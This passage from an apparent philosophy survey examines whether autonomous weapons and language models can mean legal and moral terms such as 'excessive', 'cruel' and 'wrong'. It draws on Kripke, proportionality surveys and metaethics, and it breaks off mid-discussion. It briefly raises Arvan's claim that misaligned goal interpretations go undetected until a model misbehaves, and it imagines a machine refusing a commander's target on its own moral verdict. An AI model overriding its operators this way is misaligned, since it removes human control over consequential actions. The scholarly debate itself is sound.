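Every sum you have ever done fits both addition and quus. If you meant quus, you should now answer 5. The suggestion that you meant quus is absurd, but Kripke asks what fact about you makes it false.

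The engineers whose classifier learned "lies still" lacked evidence, since they could not tell from the training film which rule it had learned. Kripke's sceptic lets you inspect your whole history and everything in your mind, and still asks what makes it the case that you meant plus. Having learned to add by counting two heaps together doesn't settle the question, he argues, because by "count" you could have meant something that works differently for heaps of 57 or more. Your disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle it either, because you are also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and you have no disposition at all about numbers too long to read in a lifetime. In any case, how you would answer does not establish how you should.

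Kripke argues that building a rule into a machine does not solve the problem, since any real machine is finite and can break down. A simple eight-bit adder, for example, has no room for a result above 255, so when given 200 and 100 it outputs 44. This could be a failed addition or the correct result of a different operation that matches addition only up to 255. The wiring is the same on either description, so engineers who call 44 an error do so because they wanted the machine to add.

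The sceptic could say the same about "medical vehicle". If every medical vehicle a soldier has seen had a driver, her past use of the phrase fits both "medical vehicle" and "medical vehicle with a driver". If the argument proves that the weapon's code is meaningless, it proves the same about her words, so it cannot show that she means something by the phrase and the weapon doesn't.

Kripke's solution is that no fact about an individual determines what she means. He attributes this view to Wittgenstein, though many Wittgenstein scholars reject that reading. On this view, we say that a pupil means plus when her answers agree with ours often enough for us to treat her as someone who adds. People might treat a machine the same way if they could rely on its answers and correct its mistakes. Other philosophers think there is a fact about what the pupil means, and they would have to say whether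 the same kind of fact could be true of a machine.

People with similar bodies and upbringings mostly extend a rule in similar ways, so a sergeant doesn't have to tell recruits that the rule about prisoners applies every day of the week. Armies have long experience of how soldiers extend rules, but very little of how a new program will. A commander therefore has reason to trust the program less than her soldiers until she has more evidence about it, even if its terms mean the same as hers.

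### Concrete instructions and abstract laws

In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman of West Point, the American army's military academy, argues that following the law is much harder than advocates of law-abiding weapons tend to assume. He contrasts legal rules with computer instructions, such as this one for a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape: "If the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right". Drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, Schieman calls this instruction maximally concrete. Nobody can understand such a rule without knowing how to apply it. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol, however, requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. A pilot can understand that sentence and still not know whether she has to fly over the harbour a second time before she attacks.

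Schieman identifies three difficulties, the first of which he calls the heterogeneity of rules. Laws range from very specific to very general, and some permit while others require or forbid. Rules also differ in where they get their authority. A child may be punished for ignoring an order to put her plate in the dishwasher, but if she moves a pawn across the whole board, she is no longer playing chess. Most people see the difference without being able to define it, but a programmer has to represent it explicitly.

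The second difficulty is semantic variation. Depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, the rule about precautions could forbid a great deal or almost nothing. Schieman cites research by Igor Grossmann and colleagues, who found that people's ordinary use of the word reflects social norms and the particular context, so its meaning may vary between communities. Words like "excessive" pose a further problem because they also express an evaluation. Even plain rules have unstated exceptions. When Schieman tells his son not to hit people, he probably means that the boy should never hit anyone who isn't physically hurting him, and he finds that he cannot state all the exceptions.

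His last difficulty, global reasoning, arises because most laws cannot be applied in isolation. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". The U.S. Army's 1956 field manual interprets this as a ban on assassination and on offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive". Someone who read only the 1907 sentence would be unlikely to realize that it covered rewards.

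Rules can also conflict. The first Geneva Convention of 1949 protects medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be in use for medical care, because insurgents used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. According to Schieman, reconciling the two rules requires knowing the circumstances as well as the texts. The tracked robot, which carries ammunition one way and patients the other, would be a hard case under both rules.

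These are all reasons to expect the task to be difficult, but Schieman himself says the problems may be solvable, since humans have solved them to some extent. The contrast between concrete instructions and abstract laws doesn't by itself show a difference in meaning, because a whole program can have properties that its single instructions lack. For example, a chess program can reliably avoid exposing its king even though it consists of instructions as simple as the one about the tape, none of which need mention an exposed king.

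Schieman comes closer to a difference in meaning when he answers the objection that commanders need machines that comply with the law, whether or not the machines are following it. He is partly sympathetic, but he adopts the philosopher Paul Boghossian's distinction between complying with a rule and following it. On this view, an agent follows a rule only if it accepts the rule, and this acceptance explains its action and makes it rational. Schieman gives the example of typing in his office with his shoes on. He complies with a possible rule that computer users must wear shoes, but he isn't following it, because the rule has nothing to do with why he is wearing them.

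A network trained on examples of lawful attacks might comply with the ban on targeting civilians in the same way. Explicit code comes closer to meeting Boghossian's standard, because the rule explains the result: Arkin's governor cancelled the attack on the funeral because the prohibition was in its database. But the governor would apply any other rule just as readily, so it is hard to say that it accepts this one. Its rules therefore differ from human moral rules in practical force, and that difference could remain even if engineers overcame all three of Schieman's difficulties.

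### Working out what is relevant

A rule is of little use to an agent that cannot tell which facts are relevant to it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, Klincewicz (2015) argues that an ethical weapon would have to solve the frame problem. In its philosophical sense, this is the problem of finding the relevant information and knowing when to stop looking. He explains it with Daniel Dennett's story about three robots.

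The first robot has to fetch a battery from a room that contains a bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too, and it destroys the battery and the robot. Engineers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off while this robot is still deducing that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot can separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it spends all its time identifying the irrelevant ones, and the bomb goes off again.

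Klincewicz concludes that a governor that examined every possible consequence of an attack would never act, while one that did not would act rashly. Arkin's prototype is closer to the first robot. It checks a short list of conditions, so it will not freeze, but nothing outside the list can affect its decision. If the list had no entry for casualties on driverless machines, the wounded man would not affect the governor's decision, just as the bomb did not affect the robot's.

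Klincewicz adds a representation problem, since a machine must be able to represent relevant facts before it can search for them. In Dennett's story, the command `PULLOUT(wagon, room, t)` already refers to a wagon and a room, and in Arkin's convoy scenario, the aircraft has already "discriminated" the convoy. Both examples start after the grounding and recognition problems have been solved.

Judging relevance seems to be part of having a concept. Someone who thought that an ambulance's colour mattered as much as its cargo would not share the soldier's concept of a medical vehicle, even if he had labelled every vehicle correctly so far. This makes the frame problem better evidence of a difference in meaning than any of Schieman's three difficulties, at least for programs that only check a fixed list. It is weaker evidence about machines in general. Klincewicz himself thinks the problem seems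 solvable, perhaps by a hybrid system in which networks sort information by relevance before a symbolic program reasons about it. He did not consider solutions based on machine learning, and language models have become much better at using context since then.

His main argument actually assumes that engineers will succeed:

1. To act ethically, a weapon must solve the frame and representation problems, at least approximately.
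2. Any solution will require enormously complex software.
3. More complex software tends to have more bugs.
4. Attackers can exploit bugs to take control of a system.
5. So the software that lets a weapon act ethically also makes it easier to hijack.

Klincewicz infers that nobody should deploy such weapons. The link between complexity and bugs is well established, but his conclusion also requires a comparison of harms, and he admits he assumes that hijacked weapons would do much more damage than soldiers who break the law. Some of his evidence is also weaker than it sounds. Militants in Iraq intercepted and recorded video from Predator drones, but that is very different from controlling one.

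He considers cutting the weapon off from all communication, which would make it very hard to hijack. But it would then be useful mainly in stable, predictable places such as open desert or water, and he thinks it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for what it did. These points matter to an army deciding whether to buy the weapon, but they don't affect what the weapon's terms mean, just as a sentry who takes a bribe still knows what an intruder is.

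### Too strict or too loose

A designer who cannot list every relevant fact might let the machine interpret its rules for itself. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that the designer must then choose between too little flexibility and too much. He calls the problem a trilemma because a third option, having the machine learn from human behaviour, also has faults.

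Suppose a programmer gives each moral term one strict meaning. She might define respect for humanity as a ban on using physical force against anyone who isn't harming someone else. The machine then could not drag a man off a bridge that was about to collapse. She could add an exception for bridges, but people have no agreed list of exceptions to moral rules, and Arvan doubts that values such as kindness and friendship could ever be reduced to such a list.

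If the machine is instead free to choose among interpretations, it could choose a bad one. Arvan's example is the film *I, Robot*, in which a computer with a rule against letting humans come to harm decides to protect humanity by enslaving it. Less dramatically, a weapon with some freedom to interpret "taking a direct part in hostilities" might include the farmers who sell the enemy bread.

The remaining option is to let the machine learn its interpretations from what people do. People lie, steal and kill, so it may learn to do the same, and its designers may be unable to predict what it will learn.

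Arvan tests his argument on GenEth, a program that Anderson and Anderson built to derive ethical principles from cases judged by ethicists. On 24 questions, its answers matched those of five ethicists 88 per cent of the time. Arvan objects that the questions were easy, such as whether a car should take control to avoid a bale of hay. He then imagines two families of friends driving side by side. GenEth could steer into the second family's car, killing three children but preventing a pile-up that might kill six people. He thinks it would almost certainly do so, and that many people would be horrified. He bases his prediction of GenEth's choice on its principles, and did not run the program on the case.

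Arvan proposes solving this problem by copying how people handle it. He argues that they rely on mental time travel, the ability to imagine possible pasts and futures and to care about them. Someone tempted to steal imagines getting caught or feeling guilty, and decides not to risk it. In Arvan's view, the same worry about regret keeps people from adopting interpretations that would horrify others. He cites studies in which prompting people to think about their futures made them less inclined to lie or cheat, and another in which inhibiting mental time travel with magnetic brain stimulation made moral decisions worse. These studies link foresight to conduct, but they are only indirect evidence about how people interpret words.

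A machine with this ability would go through roughly six steps:

1. Estimate which people around it are generally motivated by fairness, which for Arvan includes avoiding coercion, helping others and compromising fairly.
2. Treat those people as the moral community.
3. Find out which interpretations of a moral term they accept.
4. Choose the best one for the situation from within or near that range.
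5. Change its interpretation if they object.
6. Let its choice become part of the community's evolving standards.

An obvious objection is that "coercion" and "fairness" also need interpreting. Arvan replies that a machine with human abilities and motives would interpret them as people do. This resembles the practical answer to Kripke's sceptic, that similar creatures extend rules in similar ways, and it works only to the extent that the machine resembles us. The proposal is harder to apply in war, because two armies may accept different interpretations and a weapon that learns from objections may receive them only after it has killed someone.

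Arvan identifies a difference between human terms and strict code. A community changes how it uses a word like "harm" through argument, so a fixed definition can stop matching that use even if it once matched perfectly. Regular updates would reduce the gap. Arvan also recognises that too much flexibility is a danger with people as well as machines, because people are good at finding interpretations that excuse what they want to do.

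Arvan has since become more pessimistic. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), he claims to have proved that people can never know whether a language model has learned a misaligned interpretation of its goals until it misbehaves. This claim is separate from undecidability, the mathematical result that no general method can answer certain questions about every program. If knowledge requires ruling out every other rule that fits the evidence so far, Arvan may be right, but then nobody knows how a soldier interprets her orders either. A commander needs good grounds for expecting one interpretation rather than another, and can have them without a proof.

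### Law by rote and law by argument

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2016) argues that the ideal of the rule of law requires people to automate as much of it as they can. Under that ideal, impartial principles govern everyone, but human judges and police officers are biased, tired and weak-willed. Programmers could take their time writing a machine's rules, and other people could check them for bias. The machine would then apply the rules without anger or fatigue. Legal work is also divided into roles, so a machine would need to master only one. MacIntosh thinks a machine general would be easier to build than a machine soldier, because recognising objects is harder for computers than reasoning about descriptions of them.

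He acknowledges that his case may depend on what law is. On the *rote* conception, law is a set of unambiguous rules that officials apply literally, and it looks fully automatable. On the *deliberation* conception, law is a continuing argument about ambiguous rules and how they apply to particular cases. A machine could still obviously handle parking fines and most tax returns, but it is less obvious that it could do a judge's work.

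MacIntosh thinks a machine could apply a general rule to a new case. He imagines one that picks at random one of the interpretations offered by the parties to a case and searches past decisions for premises that would support it. If it finds them, it gives the verdict with the argument, and otherwise it tries another interpretation. A reader who didn't know about the random choice might find the verdict acceptable. Human judges, he suggests, also start with an interpretation that seems right to them and look for support afterwards. He concludes that machines can produce good enough law because "good enough is all that law ever is".

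MacIntosh has a point about the penumbra, where several answers may be defensible and a machine need not find a single correct one. But his judge relies on lawyers to supply the interpretations, and the weapon above the tracked robot has nobody to argue for either side. Random choice also conflicts with the impartiality he wants from automation. Two weapons could treat identical robots on the same road differently, and the medics could not know how to keep theirs safe. Making the first decision binding on later ones would avoid this, but the robot's protection would still have depended on chance, whereas a soldier could have decided by asking what the rule was for.

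MacIntosh also sees a limit to automation even on the rote conception. Understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, and no further law covers every such case. A machine that obeyed blindly would therefore obey in some cases when it shouldn't, and it would not fully understand what law is. This applies to any weapon that can only check its stored rules.

He sets two standards for using such machines. Early in the article, he says a robot needs only enough morality for its task. Later, he says people should let a device choose its own behaviour only when it can do the right things for the right reasons in the contexts where it works. A device that could do this would, he says, be a full moral agent, and he adds that a full moral and legal agent "must care". Autonomous weapons choose their own targets, so they seem to fall under the stricter standard, and skill in applying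 rules would not be enough to meet it.

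## Evaluative words such as "excessive" and "wrong"

The rule of proportionality appears in Article 51(5)(b) of the first Additional Protocol, which forbids civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who studied the customary law of war, found that state practice makes the rule binding in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

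Cameras and maps may help a weapon estimate how many people are in a house. Whether their deaths would be excessive is a further question. The obvious way for a program to answer it is to compare two quantities:

```
excessive = civilian_harm > rate * military_advantage
```

The treaty does not define any of the three terms on the right. Sari's *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* reports that lawyers still debate how to measure the two sides, how to compare them and where excess begins. When states negotiated the treaty in the 1970s, some opposed the rule entirely because it would in effect permit attacks that killed civilians. Others found the draft too uncertain and wanted to narrow or delete it. A third group thought that a ban on all civilian harm was unrealistic and that some limit was better than none. The states eventually agreed on a limit but did not set a numerical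 threshold.

### What a program must assume to compute "excessive"

The program first needs a scale for civilian harm. The treaty lists deaths, injuries and damage to objects, "or a combination thereof", so the designers must decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death and whether a bakery counts for more than a garage. They must also decide how to treat risk. An attack certain to kill 5 people and one with a 5 per cent chance of killing 100 both kill 5 on average, but a commander might reasonably see them differently.

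Copying human judgement would not settle these choices. Sari points out that the law leaves no room for weighing civilians by citizenship or allegiance, which commanders may be tempted to do. According to Slovic, in *Valuing life*, people also value a life highly when it is the only one at risk, and less when it is one of many. Suppose engineers reproduced this pattern by scoring harm as the square root of the number of deaths. One attack that killed 100 people would score 10, while 100 attacks that killed one person each would score 100 in total. A commander could lower her score by combining small attacks into a large one, though just as many people would die. Adding up the deaths avoids this problem, but it departs from the way people judge.

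Military advantage is no easier to measure. Arkin's governor used a rating from 1 to 5 that a person entered. The value of destroying a bridge depends on whether the enemy plans to cross it and whether another bridge still stands nearby, so the bridge has no fixed value.

Even with both scales in place, the verdict can depend on the exchange rate. Suppose an enemy lorry full of artillery shells is standing in a village street. The program expects an attack to kill 3 civilians, injure 5 and destroy 2 houses. Its designers count a death as 1, an injury as 0.2 and a house as 0.5:

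```
civilian_harm = 3 + (5 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.5) = 5
```

Two officers accept that the military advantage is worth 10 points and that this balances 4 units of harm. The first thinks harm is excessive as soon as it outweighs the advantage, which means anything above 4 units. The second thinks "excessive" means far too much, and she allows up to 6 units.

| | Rate | Most harm allowed | Expected harm | Verdict |
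|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 0.4 | 4 | 5 | Excessive |
| Second officer | 0.6 | 6 | 5 | Not excessive |

Both positions are defensible. Boogaard, in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, remarks that it is tempting to picture a pair of scales, an image that fits the first officer's position. *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, published by JINSA, an American think tank that promotes military ties with Israel, supports the second officer's position. It argues that "excessive" suggests harm much greater than the advantage, rather than slightly greater. The result also depends on the other weights. If the designers had counted an injury as half a death, the harm would have come to 6.5, and both officers would have forbidden the attack.

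### How far commanders agree

Human commanders have no agreed rate either. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues surveyed 234 American and Israeli military officers, 289 academic experts from 11 countries and 960 American laypeople about attacks on two targets, an enemy headquarters and a fairly small airbase. Participants who considered a target legitimate could say that no civilian deaths were acceptable, say that almost any number was, state a maximum, or decline to give a reasoned answer. These details of the survey come from the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019).

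For the headquarters, the median maximum was 50 deaths among the officers who gave a figure and 125 among the academics. The middle half of the figures spanned 183 deaths for the officers and 450 for the academics. So about a quarter of these officers would have accepted at least 183 deaths, while half would have accepted no more than 50. If an attack were expected to kill 100 civilians, half of them would have called it excessive and at least a quarter would not.

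Officers and academics did agree in allowing more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, whereas laypeople's answers were nearly the same for both. Irrelevant details, such as the order of the questions, influenced the academics as much as the laypeople but had no significant effect on the officers. The participants were judging short written scenarios, and real commanders with better intelligence and their own lawyers might agree more. But in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan said of the right rate that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

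Political views also affect these judgements. In an experiment described in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, 331 lawyers and legal academics judged whether a planned targeted killing was proportionate. About 91 per cent of the hawks said it was, compared with 52 per cent of the doves, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. The importance of the goal and the harm to rights also influenced their answers, apparently in much the same way for both groups.

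There is therefore no single extension of "excessive" for a program to match, because competent people draw its boundary in different places. A program could match one officer's judgments, or the median officer's. The law judges a commander by whether her decision was reasonable, and more than one answer may be reasonable. A program whose rate fell within that range would often comply with the law, and it would apply the same rate every day. Someone would still have to choose the rate, which means judging how much harm is too much. If the rate gave a monstrous answer, a commander could see that and reject it, but the program would have only the rate to go by.

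### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Lawyers tend to explain "excessive" with another evaluative word. In 2007, before deploying to Iraq, Wright attended a course for American army lawyers and asked a panel of experts whether there was any consensus about what counted as excessive. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was unreasonable. A programmer who used either answer as a specification would then have to encode "conscience" or "unreasonable".

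Many words in the laws of war combine evaluation with substantial description. Philosophers call these thick terms. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid "cruel treatment" of people taking no active part in the fighting. Someone who calls a guard cruel describes what he did and condemns him for it. The programmer would like a rule that keeps the description and leaves out the condemnation.

A programmer defining "cruel" might start with "causes severe pain". But a surgeon who has run out of anaesthetic and saws off a crushed leg causes severe pain without being cruel, and a guard who tells a prisoner every evening that he will go home in the morning is cruel without causing any physical pain. The programmer could change the rule to "intends someone to suffer". But a drill sergeant may intend his recruits to suffer on a long march so that they survive the next battle, and that isn't cruel.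 A guard who leaves prisoners in the sun because he can't be bothered to move them is cruel, though he doesn't intend them to suffer. The programmer can keep adding clauses, but she must already be able to recognise cruelty to know which ones to add.

The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that there may be no purely descriptive rule for applying a word like "cruel". If cruelty were a descriptive property with an attitude attached, an outsider who did not understand why people condemned cruelty could still learn to apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell saw no reason to assume that this is always possible. The acts that people call cruel may have nothing in common that anyone could pick out without understanding the condemnation. Philosophers call such a collection shapeless.

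McDowell could accept that two acts alike in every descriptive respect must be equally cruel. So someone could, in principle, list full descriptions of all past cruel acts, but no one could tell from the list whether the next act was cruel. McDowell requires the outsider to understand the evaluation, but not to share it. An anthropologist can learn what a community admires by imagining its point of view, and a torturer may understand cruelty very well.

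Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Nobody could do this if cruel acts had no descriptive pattern in common. A machine might learn that pattern even if nobody can write it down. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't show that a creature unlike us would find the pattern. A group of jokes may have nothing in common except that they make people laugh, and someone with a sense of humour will predict whether people will laugh at a new joke far better than someone who has only studied the jokes' descriptive features.

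### Separating the description from the evaluation

R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn, unlike McDowell, held that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick term can be separated. Everyday experience gives their view some support. An atheist can learn which remarks a congregation will call blasphemous without thinking that blasphemy matters. A soldier who thinks military honour is nonsense usually knows what his regiment would call dishonourable. If people can follow the use of a word without accepting its evaluation, a machine might too.

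But unlike most machines, the atheist and the soldier have evaluations of their own, and they know what it is like to hold something sacred or to feel ashamed. So these examples show that a person can follow an evaluation without sharing it, as McDowell allowed, but not that something with no evaluations at all could do the same.

In his reply to McDowell, Blackburn grants that the things a group reacts to may be shapeless, meaning that they have nothing in common apart from the reaction. The things people find funny, for example, share only the fact that people laugh at them. Blackburn finds this unsurprising if evaluation is a reaction that people project onto the world, and it allows him to treat the attitude as separate from the description. His reply works even if no descriptive rule picks out the things people react to, so it doesn't help the programmer, who needs such a rule.

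If McDowell is right about "excessive", a table of exchange rates could match the judgments of good commanders in the cases its designers considered and still fail in the next one. *In Bello Proportionality* responds similarly to the survey of officers and academics. It doubts that experts who disagree so widely can offer practical guidance, and suggests understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Excessive harm would then presumably be harm that a decent and competent commander would refuse to cause. That may be good advice for training officers, but a programmer could not turn it into a calculation.

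### Whether a machine without attitudes could mean "wrong"

"Wrong" describes an act much less specifically than "cruel" does. If you hear only that an officer did something wrong, you don't know whether he shot a prisoner or forged a leave pass. Theories of what "wrong" means therefore have to explain its evaluative part directly, and they differ on whether a machine can mean the same thing by it.

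According to naturalist realism, some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, and their wrongness is part of the natural world that the sciences study. In his 1988 version, Richard Boyd compares moral words to words such as "water". People used "water" to refer to H2O long before they knew any chemistry, because H2O regulated their use of the word. Boyd thought "good" similarly refers to a cluster of things, such as friendship and cooperation, that meet human needs and tend to support one another, because over time these things regulate how people use "good".

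On this theory, a machine without attitudes could mean "wrong". Its symbol would need the right causal connection to wrongness, but the machine wouldn't have to disapprove of what it detected. Engineers would find the connection hard to establish. Even the classifier meant to identify noncombatants may have detected only the absence of a rifle, and annotators who agree about rifles may disagree about wrongness. If the engineers succeeded, the machine's term would have the right extension and arguably express the right concept, but it might have no practical force. Boyd would not count this against the machine, because he thought people too could judge an act wrong without being moved to avoid it.

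Expressivists hold that people use "wrong" mainly to express attitudes, not to describe acts. Someone who says that shooting prisoners is wrong is expressing disapproval of it. C. L. Stevenson, who defended an early version of this view in 1937, added that people use moral words to change one another's attitudes. A machine without attitudes would have no disapproval to express. If it displayed the word "wrong", it might convey its programmer's disapproval, as a no-smoking sign conveys the landlord's, but the word would have only derived meaning.

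Some machines might have attitudes, depending on what attitudes are. If disapproval is a feeling, a machine has to be able to feel in order to disapprove. Allan Gibbard instead explains moral judgement through states such as accepting a norm or making a plan, which he identifies by how they guide action and discussion. A machine could perhaps have states like these. The governor's prohibitions guide action in a limited way, by blocking attacks, but the governor does not defend them to anyone or hold anyone else to them.

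Expressivism has its own difficulty with sentences that use "wrong" without expressing disapproval. An officer can say "If bombing the bridge is wrong, ordering someone to bomb it is wrong" without disapproving of either act. If she later decides that the bombing is wrong, she can infer that the order would be wrong too. Peter Geach argued that this inference works only if "wrong" means the same in both places, so its meaning cannot simply be the disapproval she voices in one of them. Expressivists have offered several replies, but none has won general agreement. A program using deontic logic can easily draw such inferences, the part of moral reasoning that expressivists find hardest to explain, even though it lacks the attitudes they consider basic.

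Motivational internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is at least slightly motivated not to do it. Both realists and expressivists can accept this view. The standard objection is the amoralist, who knows that theft is wrong and does not care. Hare thought such a person uses "wrong" as if in quotation marks, to mean only what other people call wrong.

Smith defended Hare's side in 1994 with the example of a man blind from birth. A device lets him feel the colours of objects through his skin, so he applies "red" as reliably as anyone. People can still disagree about whether he has the concept of red, which shows that reliable use does not settle the question. They could likewise disagree about whether a machine that perfectly sorted wrong acts from permissible ones had the concept of wrongness.

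If internalism is true, a machine that cannot be motivated cannot judge an act wrong. It is less clear whether the governor is such a machine, because its prohibitions do stop it from firing. But if being motivated against an act means only having an internal state that prevents it, then a thermostat is motivated not to overheat the house, and that standard seems too loose. Smith's version of internalism requires only that people be motivated by their moral judgments if they are practically rational. A soldier could be so depressed that she knows she should help a wounded man but feels no inclination to do it, and on Smith's version her lack of motivation is a failure of rationality. If an engineer disconnected the governor's prohibitions from its trigger, nobody would call the governor irrational. This suggests that the connection between the prohibitions and the trigger was never the kind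 internalists have in mind.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised Moral Twin Earth in the early 1990s as an objection to theories like Boyd's. It adapts a story by Hilary Putnam about a planet exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. The people there call this liquid "water". If one of us says "Water is H2O" and one of them says "No, it isn't", they are not disagreeing, because they are talking about different liquids.

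On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" much as we do. They praise and blame with these words, use them to decide what to do, and usually act accordingly. But different properties regulate the words in the two communities. Suppose that our use of "right" ultimately depends on how well acts turn out for everyone, while theirs depends on whether acts conform to certain duties. Perhaps they also feel guilt more readily than we do, and sympathy less. If one of us says that it is right to kill one innocent person to save five, and one of them says that it isn't, then on Boyd's theory the two speakers mean different things by "right" and so don't disagree, as in the water case. Horgan and Timmons find it much more plausible that they disagree about what is right. They conclude that the properties that regulate a moral word do not determine its meaning.

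The same test applies to machines. In one machine, the symbol `WRONG` has exactly the causes that lead a commander to call attacks wrong, but the machine uses it only to sort old records. In another, a different property triggers the symbol, such as the total number of expected deaths, soldiers and civilians alike. This second machine rejects attacks it labels `WRONG`, objects when its operator proposes one, asks for reasons and sometimes changes its verdict in response. On Boyd's theory, only the record sorter could mean what the commander means. Moral Twin Earth suggests that the second machine has the better claim to share the commander's meaning. If it refused to attack a barracks that the commander considered a legitimate target, we would naturally say that they disagreed about whether the attack was wrong.

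This would make a shared meaning less reassuring, because a machine could mean what we mean by "wrong" and still approve an attack that nearly everyone would condemn, as the people of Moral Twin Earth might. Humans who share a meaning can also disagree about cases. The two officers who judged the lorry mean the same thing by "excessive", which is why they can argue about whether the word applies. Two programs with rates of 0.4 and 0.6 compute different functions, and their outputs conflict only because people treat both as answers to the same question.

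Some philosophers don't trust the intuition behind the test. David Copp argues that we may translate the other planet's word as "good" because that is our closest word, even if the meanings differ. Janice Dowell doubts that knowing our own language makes us good judges of what words mean in an imaginary one. Intuitions about machines deserve even more suspicion, because a symbol's English name can create the impression of a disagreement. If the machine refused to attack the barracks and displayed only `Q17`, the commander would have to study how it used `Q17` before she had any reason to treat the refusal as a moral objection.

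### Stenseke on moral meaning and computation

Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University in Sweden, writes in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) that researchers who build ethical machines have paid relatively little attention to these debates. The paper examines how much time and memory a computer needs to solve moral problems. A problem is tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, and intractable if it grows faster, for example by doubling with each added item.

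Stenseke illustrates the difference with a salad bar. If ingredients can taste good separately but awful together, finding the best salad from 30 ingredients means comparing more than a billion combinations (2^30 − 1). Choosing among 30 military targets could be just as hard, because several attacks together may do much more harm than the sum of their separate harms. For example, a hospital might still be reachable if one of two bridges were destroyed, but not if both were. He concludes from problems like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. But people face similar limits, and a weapon could be useful without being perfect.

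These difficulties arise even if everyone agrees what the words mean. Stenseke treats meaning as a separate problem, because an agent that follows the rule "if X, do Y" needs some understanding of X and Y, which formal logic does not supply. Thick words such as "courageous" make this harder, because when we call someone courageous we assume something about her inner life. Stenseke suggests that this assumption may make sense only to an agent that can relate it to its own experience. In his view, how much this adds to the computational difficulty depends on which account of moral language is right.

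Stenseke argues that if moral words have definitions that make moral statements true or false, handling their meaning takes no more computation than the logic a program uses. That logic can already require a lot. Deontic logic is a modal logic, and for several standard modal logics, most computer scientists believe there is no fast general way to check whether a formula is true in every case. Someone would also have to find the definitions. Stenseke thinks this is feasible in an extremely limited world, such as that of a toaster for which "this toast is bad" means that the bread is burnt.

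A sceptic might instead appeal to Rice's theorem, which implies that every property of what programs compute is undecidable, unless all programs have it or none do. Stenseke argues by analogy that as long as people disagree about what moral words mean, no moral language can be decidable, meaning that no algorithm could always answer its questions. The analogy is weak because Rice's theorem is about a method that must work for every program, whereas the officers who disagreed about the lorry were using two rules that a pocket calculator could apply. More computing power would not help them agree on which rule was right.

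The meaning of moral words may instead lie in their use. Stenseke notes that expressivism and similar theories often presuppose a human psychology, which makes them hard to analyse computationally. He therefore turns to David Lewis, who explained linguistic conventions as solutions to coordination problems, like driving on the same side of the road. A computer can find some stable solutions to such problems quickly, but finding the one that is best for everyone may be intractable. A bad convention can also be stable, because nobody gains by abandoning it alone. An army could settle into using "excessive" much too permissively, and a program that matched the army's use would be just as permissive.

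Robert Brandom's theory of use fits moral argument more closely. He describes language as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which anyone who makes a claim commits to defending it. A commander who calls an attack proportionate must be ready to say why, and may have to withdraw the claim if her reasons fail. Stenseke thinks this could help explain how people cooperate through moral talk, but says we can only speculate about what computation a machine would need to join in.

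## Moral concepts learned from human language

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. If you ask one whether a guard is cruel when he tells a prisoner every evening that he will go home in the morning, it will probably say yes and explain why. It learned the word "cruel" from sentences in which people had used it, not from a definition it was given. It can also defend its answer and revise it when someone objects, which at least resembles Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons. Arkin's governor can do none of this, so arguments that its symbols lack moral meaning may not apply to a language model.

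### How a model learns "civilian" and "cruel"

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière describe the process in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Given the words "The shelling killed eleven", it estimates a probability for every token that could come next. If the next word in the original text was "civilians", the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make that word slightly more probable in that context and other words less probable. Training repeats this step over hundreds of billions of words.

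As a result, words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Counting shows roughly why. Suppose someone counts how often three words share a sentence with four others, and gets these invented results:

| | shelter | uniform | protect | barrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| civilian | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| villager | 7 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| rifle | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a vector with four numbers. A standard measure of similarity, the cosine, is 1 for two such rows in exactly the same proportions and 0 for two rows with no contexts in common:

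```
civilian, villager: (8×7 + 1×0 + 6×5 + 0×1) / (10.05 × 8.66) = 0.99
civilian, rifle:    (8×0 + 1×3 + 6×1 + 0×9) / (10.05 × 9.54) = 0.09
```

A language model learns by prediction instead of counting, and its vectors are much longer. It also adjusts each word's vector to the sentence, so "civilian" gets a different vector in "civilian deaths" than in "a soldier in civilian clothes".

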